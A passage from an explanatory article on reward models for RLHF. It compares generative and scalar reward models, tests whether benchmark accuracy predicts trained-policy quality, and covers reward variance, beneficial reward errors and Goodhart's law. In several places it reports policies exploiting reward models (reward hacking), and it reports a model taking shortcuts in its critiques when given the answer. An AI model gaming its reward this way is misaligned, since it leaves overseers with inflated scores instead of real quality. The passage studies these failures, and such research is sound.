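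The paper also offers a plan for spending $50,000. It assumes that a human label costs $0.50, an AI label guided by human examples costs $0.05, and a pair in the automatic second stage costs $0.01. One version buys 50,000 human labels for $25,000 and spends the remaining $25,000 on 500,000 AI labels plus several million second-stage pairs. But the AI labels alone would cost the full $25,000, so the second stage would need tens of thousands of dollars more.

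The researchers' suggested stopping rule is more useful. A team would stop spending once another million curated pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the benchmark average. Between the end of their first stage and the finished 8B reward model, the average gain was about 0.28 points per million pairs. Since the early millions almost certainly added more than the later ones, a team using the 0.3-point threshold would have stopped well short of 26 million pairs.

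## Reward models that write out their reasoning

A laboratory can also try to improve its reward model by changing how the model arrives at a score. Scalar reward models, such as the Skywork and WorldPM models, output only a number. Generative reward models write a critique first, then give a score or verdict in the text. In some hybrid designs, a language model writes a critique and a linear layer turns it into a number.

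Reward models also differ in how many responses they judge at a time. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model reads two responses and picks the better one. Training a policy usually requires a score for every response, so developers who use a pairwise model have to convert its choices into scores, for example by counting how many other responses each one beats.

### Why a written critique might help

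A generative reward model can set criteria that suit the prompt before it judges the answers. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer was a bare list of 11 symptoms, and the other explained seven. A reward model that had learned to write critiques without good examples put the most weight on relevance and chose the long list. The RM-R1 model, which had learned from good examples, put the most weight on accuracy, noted errors in the list and chose the explained answer. But a critique can sound authoritative and still be wrong, as RM-R1's was when it marked down the list for including vision loss, which sickle-cell disease can cause.

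The other reason is that a generative model can use more computation to judge a response, by writing a longer critique or several different ones, while a scalar model returns the same number however often it reads the response. In a comparison published by Liu and colleagues at Skywork, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was tested on JudgeBench, a set of hard response pairs. It judged 74.8% of the pairs correctly at its low effort setting, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, coding and maths. Accuracy on knowledge questions improved less (63.0%, 62.3% and 67.5%), probably because thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact.

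### DeepSeek's method

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), mostly at DeepSeek, first tested whether written principles help a model judge pairs of responses. They had GPT-4o write principles for each pair and kept only those that led to the right verdict. With these principles, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Principles that Gemma wrote for itself raised it only to 64.0%, and GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. Filtering requires knowing the right verdict, which a developer doesn't have for new pairs, so the researchers tried to train a model to write good principles.

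1. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, reads a prompt and its responses. It writes principles, then a critique that applies them, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. It does this three times per example.
2. The researchers discard every critique that gives the highest score to the wrong response. If all three critiques are right, they discard the example as too easy.
3. They fine-tune Gemma-2-27B on about 186,000 critiques, along with 1.07 million examples of general instruction following.
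4. They continue with reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples, using GRPO. An output earns +1 if the response known to be best gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

The reward in step 4 depends only on the final scores, so training never checks whether the principles are sensible or the critique is true. The researchers also tried telling DeepSeek-V2.5 the right answer before it wrote its critique. It took shortcuts in some critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, and the researchers took this as a sign that the reinforcement learning stage was needed.

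The results of that stage depended on the optimizer's settings. The researchers tried KL penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and training was most stable with the largest. When the penalty was too small, accuracy collapsed in a few benchmark categories.

The reported accuracy is an average over four test sets: RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB. PPE Preference consists of Chatbot Arena votes, and PPE Correctness of pairs where a checkable answer decides which response is better. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The model averaged 68.8 after fine-tuning and 69.9 after reinforcement learning. A version trained without principles averaged 67.5.

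When the finished model scores responses, it can write $k$ separate critiques, with the responses in a new random order each time. The final score of response $i$ is the sum of its scores in all of them:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

A single critique can easily give two good responses the same score of 8, while the sum of scores from 32 critiques can range from 32 to 320. The researchers also trained a scalar model to predict whether a critique's scores are right. With this filter, the sum includes only the half of the critiques that the model rates highest.

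| Critiques per judgement | Generative model | Generative model with filter | Older pairwise design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | | 67.0 |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 | |

The first row is a low baseline because its critiques are sampled with some randomness. If the model always writes its most likely next word, a single critique averages 69.9. Eight critiques score 0.7 points above that, and 32 score 1.1 points above it, or 2.9 with the filter.

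If each critique independently had a 68% chance of being right, a majority of 31 critiques would be right about 98% of the time. Accuracy reached only 71%, so the critiques must share most of their mistakes. A majority vote removes random errors, but it can't correct a judgement that the model gets wrong nearly every time.

### The same base model with and without critiques

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek also trained a scalar reward model based on Gemma-2-27B with the same preference data. This comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two designs.

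| Test set | Scalar | Generative, 1 critique | Generative, 32 critiques and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

The generative model has the higher average, but the scalar model is better at predicting human votes and recognizing correct answers, even when the generative model uses 32 critiques. The generative model's advantage comes mostly from safety. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, it scored 76.1%, while the scalar model scored 51.0%, which is close to chance. On the helpfulness pairs, the scalar model was ahead, 83.0% to 80.5%.

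The design may not fully explain the safety gap. The scalar model was trained only on the preference data, while the generative model was also trained on more than a million instruction examples. Leaving those examples out of the fine-tuning stage lowered the generative model's average from 68.8 to 63.3.

The scalar model's RewardBench score may also be a mistake. In the paper's detailed results, it scores 96.7 on chat, 86.2 on hard chat, 75.7 on safety and 89.8 on reasoning, an average of 87.1. Another baseline, a pairwise scalar model, averages 81.7 in the detailed results but has a reported overall score of 87.1, so two entries seem to be swapped. If the detailed results are right, the scalar model averages 70.0 over the four test sets, level with the generative model using a single critique. Either way, the generative model beats the scalar model on safety and trails it on the other three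 categories.

On PPE Correctness, the generative model's weakness seems to be finding the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when the researchers supplied the correct answer along with the two responses.

### RM-R1 and J1

Chen and colleagues address this weakness by having the reward model solve the problem itself. RM-R1, a pairwise model, first classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights, and uses the rubric to judge both responses. For reasoning, it works out its own solution and compares both responses with it.

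To train the reward model, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write critiques for about 9,000 preference pairs. Roughly a quarter reached the wrong verdict, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the right verdicts and had it rewrite those critiques. The reward model learned to imitate the resulting critiques and was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs, receiving +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

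Much of the data came from Skywork's older set of 80,000 pairs, but the researchers left out about 30% of that set. In the omitted pairs, every rejected response contained a chat-formatting marker that the preferred responses lacked, so a reward model could have learned to spot the marker instead of judging quality.

The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 81.2 on RewardBench, RMB and RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small errors despite differences in style. The same base model, fine-tuned on the same data to give only a verdict, averaged 77.4. Only RM-R1 had reinforcement learning, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning. A fairer test used just the 9,000 pairs and no reinforcement learning. The model that imitated full critiques averaged 79.2 and the one that imitated only verdicts averaged 76.6, so writing out the reasoning added about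 2.6 points. Neither comparison includes a scalar model.

Chen and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to write out their reasoning, and the larger ones gained more from the training. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 73.9 on the three benchmarks, while an older Skywork scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 77.5. Small models may not reason well enough for their critiques to help much.

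In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) removed the need for human labels by building 22,000 pairs of responses so that they already knew which was better. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model produced the worse response by distorting the prompt and answering the distorted version. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. The team then trained Llama models with GRPO to reason and pick the better response.

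Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. On JudgeBench, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama was right 67.4% of the time with the responses in one order and 42.3% in the other. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on both orders to reduce this bias, but the 70-billion-parameter J1 still reversed about a fifth of its verdicts. They also trained a pointwise version, which scores one response at a time and is rewarded if the two scores rank the pair correctly. This version can't have position bias, but it gave both responses the same score in 8% to 17% of pairs.

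J1's gains depend heavily on what is being judged. On PPE Correctness, training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 65.7% to 72.9%. On PPE Preference, the score rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, below the 68.3% of DeepSeek's much smaller scalar model. The training data may explain part of this, since it included no human preferences. But the WorldPM reward models, which were trained on human votes, showed the same pattern. So far, reasoning seems to help reward models most in areas where developers are most likely to be able to check answers automatically.

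Agents are a possible exception, because an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can check the result. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) says reasoning reward models for agents are still under-explored. Earlier attempts had a language model score each step, in one case a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model not trained for the task. The paper argues that agents can easily exploit such scores and can't learn from them what was wrong with their reasoning, as they could from written feedback.

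### Comparison with a small scalar model

Liu and colleagues at Skywork present their results as evidence that scalar models trained on better data can beat generative ones. Their 1.7-billion-parameter scalar model averages 75.2 over seven benchmarks. No trained generative model in their comparison has an average, because each is missing scores on at least two of the seven, including RewardBench 2.

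A comparison of each generative model with the scalar ones is fairer if it uses only benchmarks where both have scores. The table uses the published scores and leaves out JudgeBench.

| Generative model | Benchmarks in common | Its average | Skywork 1.7B scalar | Skywork 8B scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 27B, 32 critiques and filter | 4 | 72.8 | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| RM-R1 32B | 3 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
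| J1 70B | 4 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 87.5 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beats two of the three generative models, despite being far smaller. The third, J1, beats it by 2 points and leads on RewardBench, PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model is far ahead of all three generative models.

The Skywork comparison lists J1 at 60.0% on JudgeBench and the small scalar model at 72.9%, but J1's figure counts a pair as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders. Random guessing gets 25% under that rule, whereas a scalar model that guesses gets 50% because the order doesn't affect its scores. When each pair is judged in only one order, J1 scores 68.9% or 72.6%, depending on which response comes first. The comparison evidently mixes the two ways of counting, since it lists DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, at 78.8%, while Whitehouse and colleagues report 68.9%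 under the stricter rule.

These results show that a lab doesn't need written reasoning to get high accuracy on current benchmarks. But the Skywork models learned from 26 million curated pairs and the generative models from between 22,000 and about 240,000, so the results don't show that scalar models are better in general. They also don't rule out a combination. None of these papers includes the obvious experiment, which is to train a generative model on the Skywork data and compare it with a scalar model of the same size.

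General reasoning models remain ahead on the hardest problems. On the reasoning part of JudgeBench, o3-mini at high effort judged 89.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.5% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model. On the knowledge part, the scalar model scored 76.6% and o3-mini 67.5%. A team might reasonably use each model where it is stronger, but it would then have to put their scores on one scale.

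### What each score costs

A scalar reward model reads a response once and writes nothing. J1's critiques settled at about 500 tokens (words or word pieces) for a pair of responses and 300 to 400 for a single response. RM-R1 can write up to 8,192 tokens per judgement, and its accuracy improved as Chen and colleagues raised this limit from 512 to 8,192.

This computation multiplies in policy training. Suppose a policy writes eight 500-token responses to a prompt, for a total of 4,000 tokens. The table uses J1's typical lengths, with 350 tokens for a pointwise critique.

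| How the eight responses get their scores | Tokens written by the reward model |
|---|---|
| Scalar model | 0 |
| Pointwise, one critique per response | 2,800 |
| Pairwise, one critique for each of the 28 pairs | 14,000 |
| Pointwise, 32 critiques per response | 89,600 |

When it writes 32 critiques of each response, the reward model generates more than 20 times as much text as the policy. Taking 32 samples raised the larger J1 model's accuracy on PPE from 69.6% to 70.4%, a small gain for that much computing.

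DeepSeek's design takes less compute than the table suggests, because one critique can score all the responses to a prompt. In a test on RMB, scoring whole lists instead of pairs changed accuracy by no more than half a point. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek also suggest writing the principles for each prompt in advance and storing them. But they say that generative models are still much less efficient than scalar ones of the same size, and that this hinders their large-scale use in reinforcement learning.

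How much written reasoning slows training depends on whether the reward model can score one batch while the policy generates the next. Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, which used a scalar reward model, spent nearly all their time generating responses. If a generative reward model as large as the policy wrote as much text on the same chips, training would take nearly twice as long. Chen and colleagues propose having the policy start on the next batch while the reward model scores the current one. If the policy needs time $T_1$ and the reward model $T_2$, each batch then takes $\max(T_1, T_2)$ instead of $T_1 + T_2$.

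They argue that the two times are often similar on complex tasks, which would make the delay minimal, but they give no measurements. The arrangement also needs enough chips to run both models at once, so it saves time but not computing. DeepSeek's argument that eight parallel critiques take little longer than one has the same limit, since all eight still have to be computed. Running both models at once also means that the policy writes each new batch before it has learned from the previous one.

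These costs matter little if a better reward model produces a much better policy. But the DeepSeek, RM-R1 and J1 papers evaluate their reward models only on fixed benchmarks, and DeepSeek's researchers leave using theirs in policy training to future work. A fair trial would train the same policy against a scalar and a generative reward model with the same total budget, so that the savings from the scalar model could go toward more preference data or longer training.

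## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers train a reward model to classify preference pairs, but they want it for its effect on a policy. Lambert calls this an objective mismatch. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the reward model's scores for the recorded pairs, not on the policy that will later learn from those scores. A reward model can therefore classify pairs more accurately by learning distinctions that never come up in the policy's responses. The investment version of the claim assumes that this improvement carries over to the policy.

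Two papers from 2024 gave early reasons to doubt that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* found that, on a question-answering dataset, moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. *It Takes Two* crossed ten reward models with ten policies and found that, beyond some point, a better reward model or a better starting policy no longer improved the result. The paper attributes this to reward models that score the policies' responses badly, even if they score other text well. Ivison and colleagues' largest gain on RewardBench also failed to improve their trained policy.

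### A plateau above a modest benchmark score

*RewardBench 2* shows saturation most clearly. It introduces a harder benchmark and checks it against trained policies. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most categories the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

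To check this, the researchers started from a version of Tülu 3 8B trained only on demonstrations, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. They trained it with PPO against 17 reward models and recorded the best checkpoint from each run. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. The table shows seven of the 17 reward models. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can't be compared.

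| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, reinforcement learning version | Tülu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3, demonstrations only | Tülu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3, demonstrations only | Tülu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3, demonstrations only | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3, demonstrations only | Tülu, with flipped labels | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
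| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3, demonstrations only | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Eight of the reward models built from Tülu 3 scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A ninth scored only 49.8, but its policy scored 60.2. Across these nine, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.26, which is not evidence of a relation with so few points. The reward models trained on flipped labels were much worse, and the policy trained with the weakest one scored only 38.0.

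The plateau doesn't prove that reward models had stopped mattering. All nine learned from the same Tülu labels, with or without the Skywork data, and a policy trained on the Tülu labels with DPO scored 60.3. The limit at about 60 may therefore come from those labels, the starting policy, or the prompts. The optimizer may also have limited the gains from better reward models. These runs used a KL penalty of 0.05, which Ivison and colleagues had to lower before their larger reward models showed a benefit. Taking the best checkpoint also hides any difference in how much the policies deteriorate when trained too long.

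### Reward models from another family

The last two rows of the table show a different problem. The researchers call a reward model on-policy if they built it from the same family of models as the policy and trained it on prompts like those the policy trains on. Otherwise they call it off-policy. (Most other authors use "on-policy" for responses that the current policy wrote.)

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4, barely above the starting point. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the worst of the three. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 are closely related, since both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Training prompts also mattered, though less. Two reward models built from Tülu 3 but trained only on Skywork's data produced policies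 that reached 57.0 and 58.5.

The Llama reward models did not misjudge responses from the starting policy. In the best-of-16 test, the responses came from the same Tülu model that PPO started from, and the three Llama reward models picked better ones than any of the other 14 did. Whatever went wrong happened once training began to change the policy. It doesn't look like typical exploitation, because a policy that exploits its reward model usually improves before it gets worse, and the best checkpoints here had hardly improved. Lowering the KL penalty to 0.0325, which should help a policy that is moving too slowly, didn't close the gap.

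The researchers also found that, on 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank responses from their own model family a little higher than other reward models did. A Llama reward model might therefore pull a Tülu policy towards Llama's habits as well as better answers, but they didn't test whether this explains the poor training results.

They advise developers to apply the recipe of the top reward model on a leaderboard to their own model, rather than download the reward model itself. Because free reward models are usually off-policy, this weakens the argument Liu and colleagues make in their study of HH-RLHF that a better reward model comes at no additional cost.

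### Where accuracy carries over

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for measurements of a reward model that predict how much people will like the policy it trains. They built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark on which DeepSeek and Meta tested their generative reward models. It contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Each of those prompts comes with 32 responses sampled from language models, so the mistakes in them are ones that models actually make.

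To validate the benchmark, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times, with a different public reward model each time.

1. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored them. Its top-scored response became the preferred one in a pair, and another response, chosen at random by rank, became the rejected one.
3. DPO trained the policy on the 8,000 pairs.
4. The nine policies and three unmodified Llama models competed anonymously on Chatbot Arena for six days and received 12,190 votes.

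The table gives each policy's Arena score, with a margin of error of about 10 points, next to the reward model's accuracy on the checkable answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original policy) | | 1178 |
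| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

The choice of reward model clearly mattered, as four of the nine didn't improve the policy. Size didn't help much, since the 340-billion-parameter model came last and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 beat the larger version. The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, so on Chatbot Arena's scale the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

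Accuracy on the Arena votes predicted these scores better than any other type of measurement, and the researchers report an overall correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted them slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

This is the best evidence for a link between accuracy and the trained policy, and the only result in this group that rests on human votes for the policies. But it has only nine points, and by the usual formula a correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also picked the best predictor after comparing a dozen metrics across many categories, which biases its correlation upward. The figures in the table give a correlation of 0.60 between accuracy on checkable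 answers and Arena score, and it drops to about 0.33 without Athene 70B. Several of the researchers helped to build the two Athene models at the top. The votes used to predict success came from the same website as the votes used to measure it, so a reward model that had learned the tastes of Arena's users would do well on both.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. But Frick and colleagues chose their nine reward models partly for high RewardBench scores, and a benchmark can lose its predictive power among top scorers while still separating good reward models from bad ones. Liu and colleagues' PPO runs on HH-RLHF included a reward model worse than guessing, and in those runs more accurate reward models generally produced better policies.

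The optimization method matters too. *RewardBench 2* compared 113 reward models under best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they picked. Best-of-n depends only on which response scores highest. DPO on pairs chosen by a reward model, as in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, likewise uses only the order of the scores. With PPO, GRPO or RLOO, the size of the gaps between scores also affects training.

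### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* works out what those gaps do. Suppose that a policy has only two possible responses to a prompt. It gives the first with probability $\pi$ and the second with probability $1-\pi$, and the reward model scores them $r_1$ and $r_2$. The average reward is $J = \pi r_1 + (1-\pi) r_2$. Training adjusts a number $z$, the log-odds of the first response, with $\pi = \sigma(z)$. Since the slope of $\sigma(z)$ is $\pi(1-\pi)$, the gradient is

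$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \pi(1-\pi)(r_1 - r_2)$$

Accuracy depends only on the sign of $r_1 - r_2$, so if the first response is better, a reward model that scores the pair 1 and −1 is as accurate as one that scores it 1 and 0.9. At $\pi = 0.5$, the first model gives a gradient of 0.5 and the second gives 0.025, so the policy learns 20 times more slowly from the second. The gradient also shrinks when $\pi$ is close to 0 or 1, because the policy then seldom produces one of the two responses.

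The paper generalizes this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of a response's score from the policy's average score. With two responses, it equals $\pi(1-\pi)(r_1-r_2)^2$. The researchers prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains it quickly. The inaccurate one gives one excellent response a far higher score than all the others, whose order hardly matters. These proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparison between reward models also assumes a policy that learns each response separately.

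Multiplying the scores fully corrects for their low variance in the two-response example with exact gradients. Multiplying both by 20 raises the gradient from 0.025 to 0.5, which has the same effect on the update as a learning rate 20 times as high. If low variance caused no other problem, a developer could fix it with one line of code.

Real training is harder to fix in this way, partly because developers estimate gradients from a few sampled responses, and multiplying the scores multiplies the sampling noise as well. There is also a KL penalty, and multiplying the rewards by 20 while leaving the penalty alone has the same effect on the best attainable policy as dividing the penalty by 20. If the developer raises both, the result is a higher learning rate under another name. (Adam, the usual rule for applying gradients, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it nearly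 cancels a constant factor anyway.)

The remaining difficulty is which responses the spread lies between. Suppose response A is truly better than B, and B is better than C, and the policy writes A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C.

| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs ranked correctly | Gradient between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.025 |
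| Y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |

X and Y both use the full range from −1 to 1, so putting them on a common scale changes nothing. X uses nearly all of its range to separate A and B from C, a response that the policy doesn't write. Stretching X until its gap between A and B is as wide as Y's would put C 40 points below A, and a single appearance of C would outweigh everything else in the batch. The researchers report that rescaling the rewards did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. So multiplying the scores can widen the gap between A and B, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. The researchers suggest training reward models to leave wider gaps between the scores of different responses, but say that the best way to raise the variance is an open question.

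Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They tested seven rewards, all on a common scale. Five were proxies trained on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in the share of prompts for which the policy had written both responses, and the other prompts used existing responses from UltraFeedback. The sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores compressed but kept in the same order, and the seventh was ArmoRM itself.

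| Reward | Variance under the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy with RLOO, three times per reward. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The policy learned much more slowly from the squeezed gold reward than from the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could even raise the gold reward faster than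 training on the gold reward itself.

The negative correlations for accuracy depend on the two rewards with perfect accuracy, which no developer has. Among the five learned proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, as the table shows, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that accuracy on other models' responses was misleading. The proxy with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses had the lowest of the five on the policy's, and the researchers report that such proxies trained policies poorly and tended to cause exploitation.

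High reward variance does not help either if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest variance for every starting policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the gold reward did not rise with it.

Low variance also affects how fast a policy improves but, in the theory, not how good it can eventually get. A laboratory with spare computing could train longer on a very accurate reward model. The researchers found that the gold reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when they kept training on a proxy. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. The result therefore matters most to teams that stop after a few passes over their prompts, as is common.

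### Errors that help

If the size and place of the gaps matter, then so do the size and place of the errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training. Their starting point is a more general form of the two-response gradient. If the responses to a prompt have nothing in common, the log-probability score (logit) of a response $y$ changes at the rate

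$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A response gains if its score is above average, and common responses gain faster than rare ones.

This rule can trap a policy on a mediocre answer. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time, and a bad one otherwise. The rewards below, of 1, 0.8 and −1, come from a simulation by Shang and colleagues, and the probabilities are invented.

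| Response | Probability | True reward | Rate with true rewards | Rate if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 10% | 0.8 | 0.160 | −0.002 |
| Bad | 89% | −1 | −0.178 | −0.018 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response gains almost nine times as fast as the excellent one. Soon the policy nearly always writes the mediocre response, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the excellent response is so rare that it hardly affects the gradient. The researchers prove that this stall can last arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. With a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy avoids the stall and goes straight to the excellent response.

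| Error in the reward model | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Scores a bad response above the best one | Harmful, because the policy can exploit it |
| Gives a middling score to a bad response that the policy often writes | Harmful, because the policy can stall on it |
| Gives a wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless the response is the best one |
| Gives a wrong score to a response that the policy almost never writes | Harmless for a while |
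| Gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy often writes | Can help, by preventing a stall |

The guarantee in the fourth row holds only "for a while." The longer training goes on, the rarer a response must be at the start for the guarantee to hold, and the required rarity grows exponentially with training time. The theory also treats only a single prompt. Learning a mediocre response doesn't necessarily get in the way of learning an excellent one when the two share features, as real answers to the same question often do.

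The trap occurs in language models, at least with rule-based rewards. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught it both. In some other cases, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

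From this theory the researchers derive a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the rejected response $y_r$ scores at least as high as the preferred response $y_c$. Harm-aware accuracy counts it only if $y_r$ also scores at least as high as $\bar r(x)$, the average that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses to that prompt:

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[r(x_i, y_{r,i}) < \max\big\{r(x_i, y_{c,i}),\ \bar r(x_i)\big\}\Big]$$

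If the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.5 and the policy's responses average 0.9, harm-aware accuracy does not count the misranking as an error, since training will push the policy away from both responses. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy. Computing it requires some samples from the policy, which take little compute compared with a training run.

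The researchers tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models each. ArmoRM again served as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less performance. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A variant that gave more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Every version of accuracy was a much weaker predictor when the researchers measured it on RewardBench 2 instead of on pairs for the prompts used in training.

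### The quality that the claim needs

A reward model with higher accuracy on a public benchmark does not always train a better policy, and for Tülu 3 it did not once the reward models were decent. If a "better" reward model instead means one that trains a better policy, then "better reward models train better policies" is true by definition. A laboratory can't use that claim to decide whether to do a training run, because it would have to do the run to find out which reward model is better.

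The useful definition of reward model quality lies between these. Before training, a team can measure how well the reward model ranks responses that the team's own policy writes to the training prompts, and how clearly it separates them. Ranking is enough for best-of-n, but separation also matters for PPO and GRPO. This definition favours Meta's practice of continuing to label fresh responses from the current policy over buying or downloading whichever reward model leads a leaderboard. It also makes a reward model a less durable investment, since one that suits the current policy may not suit its successor.

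Even this kind of quality has so far only weakly predicted how good the trained policy will be, as the results for harm-aware accuracy show. Until there is a better predictor, a laboratory has to train policies and have people compare them to learn whether its spending on reward models is improving its policies.

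## How accurate reward models are exploited on unfamiliar responses

Training changes what a policy writes, so even a reward model checked on the policy's own responses must later score unfamiliar ones. The policy exploits the reward model when it scores higher by producing responses that the reward model overrates. Some kinds of error make this easy and others hardly matter, but held-out accuracy can be the same in both cases.

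### Noise and blind spots

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy of four versions of the law to explain why their gold scores rose and then fell.

The mildest version, regressional Goodhart, comes from random noise. Suppose that a response's proxy score $\hat X$ is its gold reward $X$ plus an error $Z$, that the error has nothing to do with quality, and that both follow normal distributions. The average gold reward of responses with proxy score $\hat x$ is then

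$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

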